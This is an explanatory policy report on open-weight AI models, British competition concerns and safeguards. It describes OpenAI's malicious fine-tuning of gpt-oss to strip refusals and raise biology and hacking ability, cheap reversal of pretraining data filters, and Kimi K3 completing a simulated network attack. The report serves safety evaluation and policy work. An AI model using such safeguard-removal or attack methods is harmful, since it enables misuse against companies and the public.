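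Some evidence supports Reynolds's concern. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain at least part of its figure.

The argument also applies much better to closed models than to open ones. OpenAI could refuse to sell a model in Britain if it disliked British rules. If Moonshot publishes weights in China, people in Britain can download them regardless of Moonshot's view of British law, unless Parliament bans downloading or using them. For the same reason, a British ban on publishing weights would do little for safety while foreign developers kept publishing theirs. It would mainly affect British developers, few of which are at the frontier.

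In early December 2026, no British law specifically restricted the publication of a model's weights. The CMA's request that safety policy not reduce diversity and choice had not yet been seriously tested in the UK.

### When closed developers withhold models

Customers can also lose access to a new model because its developer considers it unsafe. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

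The decision illustrates the argument that Seger and colleagues made in 2023. Anthropic can wait until its filters are better, release the model, and tighten the filters again if they fail. A developer that publishes weights can also wait for better filters, but it cannot tighten them after release, and users can remove them.

The pause weakens one of the usual reasons businesses pay more for a closed model, which is early access to the best technology. Anthropic's customers can keep using the models already on sale, but they cannot be sure when the next one will arrive. Open models may come closer to the best closed model on sale, even if they fall further behind the best one that exists. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, so the measured gap would shrink if all the leading closed developers paused for a long time. A pause by Anthropic alone would have less effect, because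 customers could turn to OpenAI or Google.

A developer that pauses general release may still let a few selected companies use the model, which may give them an advantage over their rivals. In 2024 the CMA warned that exclusive or favourable access to leading models could entrench powerful firms. The developer may have a good safety reason for choosing customers it trusts, such as companies that repair widely used software, but a competition authority would find it hard to tell that reason from a wish to favour a partner.

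## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the evidence on making open models safer

In 2024 the CMA asked for "effective technical and policy mitigations" of the risks from open and closed models, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Releases Update on Potential Risks* (2024). It did not ask for rules that would burden open models disproportionately. Whether any measures can be effective without imposing such a burden is partly a technical question, and developers had published little evidence on it before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025.

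OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. Until then, developers of open models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests. That rate describes the model as released, but a determined criminal would modify the model first. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could before publishing it.

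### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss further. They also gave this attacker OpenAI's in-house training methods, which few real attackers would have.

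OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively to refuse dangerous requests. The team first set out to undo this training with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it complied. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model still did as well as before on general tests such as GPQA.

The team then tried to make the model more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on 264 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. They compared its biology results with those of OpenAI's closed o3 and open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and its cybersecurity results with those of o3 alone.

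| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on three | Level or slightly better on three tests, clearly better on one |
| Biology, four tests run with SecureBio | About the same on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser |
| Hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
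| Attacks on simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

SecureBio is a non-profit that evaluates biological risks from new technology. Its tests produced the least reassuring comparison between gpt-oss and o3, because gpt-oss had mostly performed worse than o3 in OpenAI's own tests.

Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused those tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking, such as poor time management or abandoning a working approach too soon.

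### From the results to the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions behind the decision to release the models: whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to "High" capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High capability means giving beginners meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after the fine-tuning. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small, and their findings contributed to the decision to release the models.

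The answer to OpenAI's first question depends on how strong an attack the team simulated. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring material OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers' methods also improve while the weights stay available, so a test from 2025 becomes a less reliable guide each year to what someone could do with the same model.

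The comparison with other open models is biased in the opposite direction. The team did not fine-tune those models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

More seriously, this kind of comparison lets the least careful developer set the standard. If Moonshot published a dangerous model without testing it, OpenAI could argue that its own similar model added little risk. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI had little margin by that measure, because in July 2025 it had treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. The researchers thought that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued, and that developers would then need new safeguards to keep releasing them safely.

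METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI feedback on the study, as did SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. Outside researchers have also criticised developers for disclosing little about another safeguard, filtering the training data. Later in August 2025, AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reported work on filtering, but that the public did not know the details of current methods or how well they worked.

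OpenAI disclosed that for gpt-oss it reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. These steps had no visible effect. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets, performed about as well as gpt-oss on general tests and no better on biology.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested a much more thorough filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a model acquires most of its core knowledge during pre-training, and developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Later safety training tends to suppress the knowledge rather than remove it, so a little more fine-tuning can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that a model that had never acquired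 the knowledge would be much harder to misuse through fine-tuning.

The team filtered the training data to remove biology that has both medical and harmful uses. A program first kept every document that contained fewer than two words from a list, which was more than 91% of the main training text. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then check the other documents and reject those it classified as too close to the unwanted topic. In the strictest version, the team skipped this second check and removed every document the word list had caught, which was simpler but also removed harmless science.

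The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on all of it. To avoid testing anything dangerous, they asked the models about related but harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

To find out how long the filter's effect would last, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had missed. The effect lasted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pre-training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text from Wikipedia did not weaken the filter's effect, though it quickly undid the best of those safeguards. A start-up that adapts a filtered model for mortgage advice is therefore unlikely to remove this protection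 by accident.

Filtering also added little to the cost of training. The small language model used 0.83% as much computation as training did, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 2,880 chip-hours, or about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. The cost depends on how much text the developer filters, not on the size of the model being trained, so it is a smaller share of the budget for larger models.

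Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried a similar approach at Anthropic with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge, and preserved its useful abilities. Two teams have thus found that filtering can be selective, though the Anthropic model still kept much of its harmful knowledge.

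### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Circuit-breaking, another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, made this much harder. But when the team combined fine-tuning with supplied information, every defence they tested failed. They point out that a model adds less danger when its user could have found the same information with a search engine.

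Filtering also seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not reliably stop models from producing abusive text. It would probably do little against fraud, since writing a persuasive email doesn't require specialised knowledge. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers do not yet understand which abilities developers can limit by choosing the training data, or how to do it well at scale.

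The most damaging evidence is an estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) that someone with suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 of computing. This is consistent with the earlier result. The safeguard withstood ten thousand training steps, more than ten times as many as other safeguards could, but a modern chip can run that many in only a few hours.

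Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, also ran their own experiments on models that predict the properties of proteins. Scientists use such models to develop medicines, and developers typically publish the weights. The team trained versions with up to 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the training data. Larger models lost more of their ability on viral proteins but kept almost all of it on other proteins. Further training on the missing data restored what was lost, and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones.

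If computing is cheap, the protection depends mainly on how hard it is to get the data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WMDP-Bio, a harmless research collection. They note that making the WMDP collections and their test questions cost more than $200,000, and they expect actually dangerous material to be harder to assemble. But most of the data for protein models is already public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves. Restricting the data could leave most open models unrestricted, while restricting the models would remove the benefit that the CMA wanted to keep.

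### The strongest open models of 2026

When AISI tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026, the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers could overcome this by retrying a few times. They did not need to fine-tune either model.

In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American closed models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

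The simulated network was an easy target because no staff or software defended it and the testers gave K3 its initial access. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about half. The agencies still concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. TechInformed reports in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* that Moonshot then published the weights under its own licence.

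The harm depends on who uses such a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and highly motivated criminals are the main concern. These criminals might also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

The largest open models are expensive to run and modify, which limits how many people can tamper with them. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version. Anyone else can then download it, so the average user's lack of skill offers less protection than it seems to.

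### How much time the gap gives defenders

Open models trail closed ones by some months, and AISI regards that lag as time to prepare. Suppose a new closed model can find a type of software flaw that earlier models missed. Its developer can offer the model to the companies that maintain the affected software and block users who seem to be planning attacks, so that the companies can repair the flaws before an equally capable open model appears.

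The repairs then have to reach everyone who uses the software. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 organisations run a faulty program and each month 15% of those still exposed install the corrected version. About 520 would still be exposed after four months, and about 320 after seven. A longer gap therefore reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker needs only one organisation that is late to install the correction.

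Some defences, such as a new vaccine, may also take longer to develop than the gap lasts. Defenders can prepare only if they have access to the best closed models, and developers may limit that access to a few partners.

The length of the gap is uncertain too. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber skills that AISI had measured. If open models followed four to seven months later, they would reach similar skills between August and November. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its earlier measurements whether open developers would repeat those gains.

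Once an open model catches up, attackers can use it cheaply. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress. Low prices and short lags make open models useful to British start-ups, but they also let attackers try more often and leave defenders less time.

### What a small developer could afford

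A small firm could afford only some of the measures, and affordability for small firms was the CMA's concern. Only some of the measures still help when other developers ignore them.

| Measure | Main cost | Could a small developer afford it? | Does it help if others do not adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | Some further fine-tuning | Yes | Little, and criminals can undo it anyway |
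| Worst-case test | $1 million or more in computing to match OpenAI's imagined attacker, plus experts | Probably not alone | Only if no equally dangerous open model is available |
| Filtering training data | About $11,500 of computing in *Deep Ignorance*, plus expert labelling | Yes, if it trains its own model | Only if attackers cannot find a similar unfiltered model |
| Staged release | Running the model as a service, and later publication | Perhaps, with a hosting partner | Little, if a rival publishes at once |
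| Stronger defences outside the model | Spending by governments and other businesses | It pays nothing directly | Yes |

A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model can avoid most of these costs, because it cannot filter the data for a pre-training run that is already finished, and a good worst-case test by the original developer already accounts for later fine-tuning. Requirements on the original developer would therefore do little to raise the cost of the kind of entry that Alpaca and Vicuna represented, as long as that developer still chose to publish its model.

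A small company that does its own pre-training is in a harder position. It could reuse the filtering code that O'Brien and colleagues published, but it could hardly copy OpenAI's test. Government testers could do some of the testing for it. In a 2025 post, AISI counted filtering and audits with full access to a model among the most important measures available. It also accepted that open models reduce market concentration, so the CMA's argument has some support from the government's own safety researchers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes more ambitious safeguards, built into a model to resist tampering, as still "early-stage and technically demanding", so they are an unsuitable requirement for small firms.

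Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI (an AI safety social enterprise) and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models), propose testing open models in proportion to their risk. They consider worst-case tests necessary for open models near the frontier, but would ask only for simplified tests of models well below it. Most small developers would need to run only the simplified tests.

Their proposal also suits Z.ai, because its models trail the closed frontier. A model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous, as Kimi K3 showed when it completed the simulated attack. If closed models keep improving, a lighter category defined by distance from the frontier will eventually include models more capable than any that existed in 2025. Tse and colleagues partly address this by advising developers to review their thresholds as risks accumulate, and by treating some abilities as unacceptable whatever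 other models can do.

Z.ai has tried staged release itself. It says it let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows that an open developer can delay release briefly and still publish the weights, but not that the delay made them safer.

Developers have so far adopted safeguards very unevenly. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 95% of frontier language models had some safeguards, compared with 1.4% of other AI models for biology. Someone who wanted an ability that one developer had filtered out could look for it in a specialised model instead. General models have the same problem, because an attacker needs only one capable open model without effective safeguards.

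Safeguards therefore do the most good on the few leading open models, most of which are Chinese. Britain could exempt its small developers from expensive tests without adding much risk, but it could not make the leading developers run them. It has more control over defences outside the model, such as how quickly organisations patch their software and whether companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures also protect against misuse of closed models and do not require any developer to keep its weights private.
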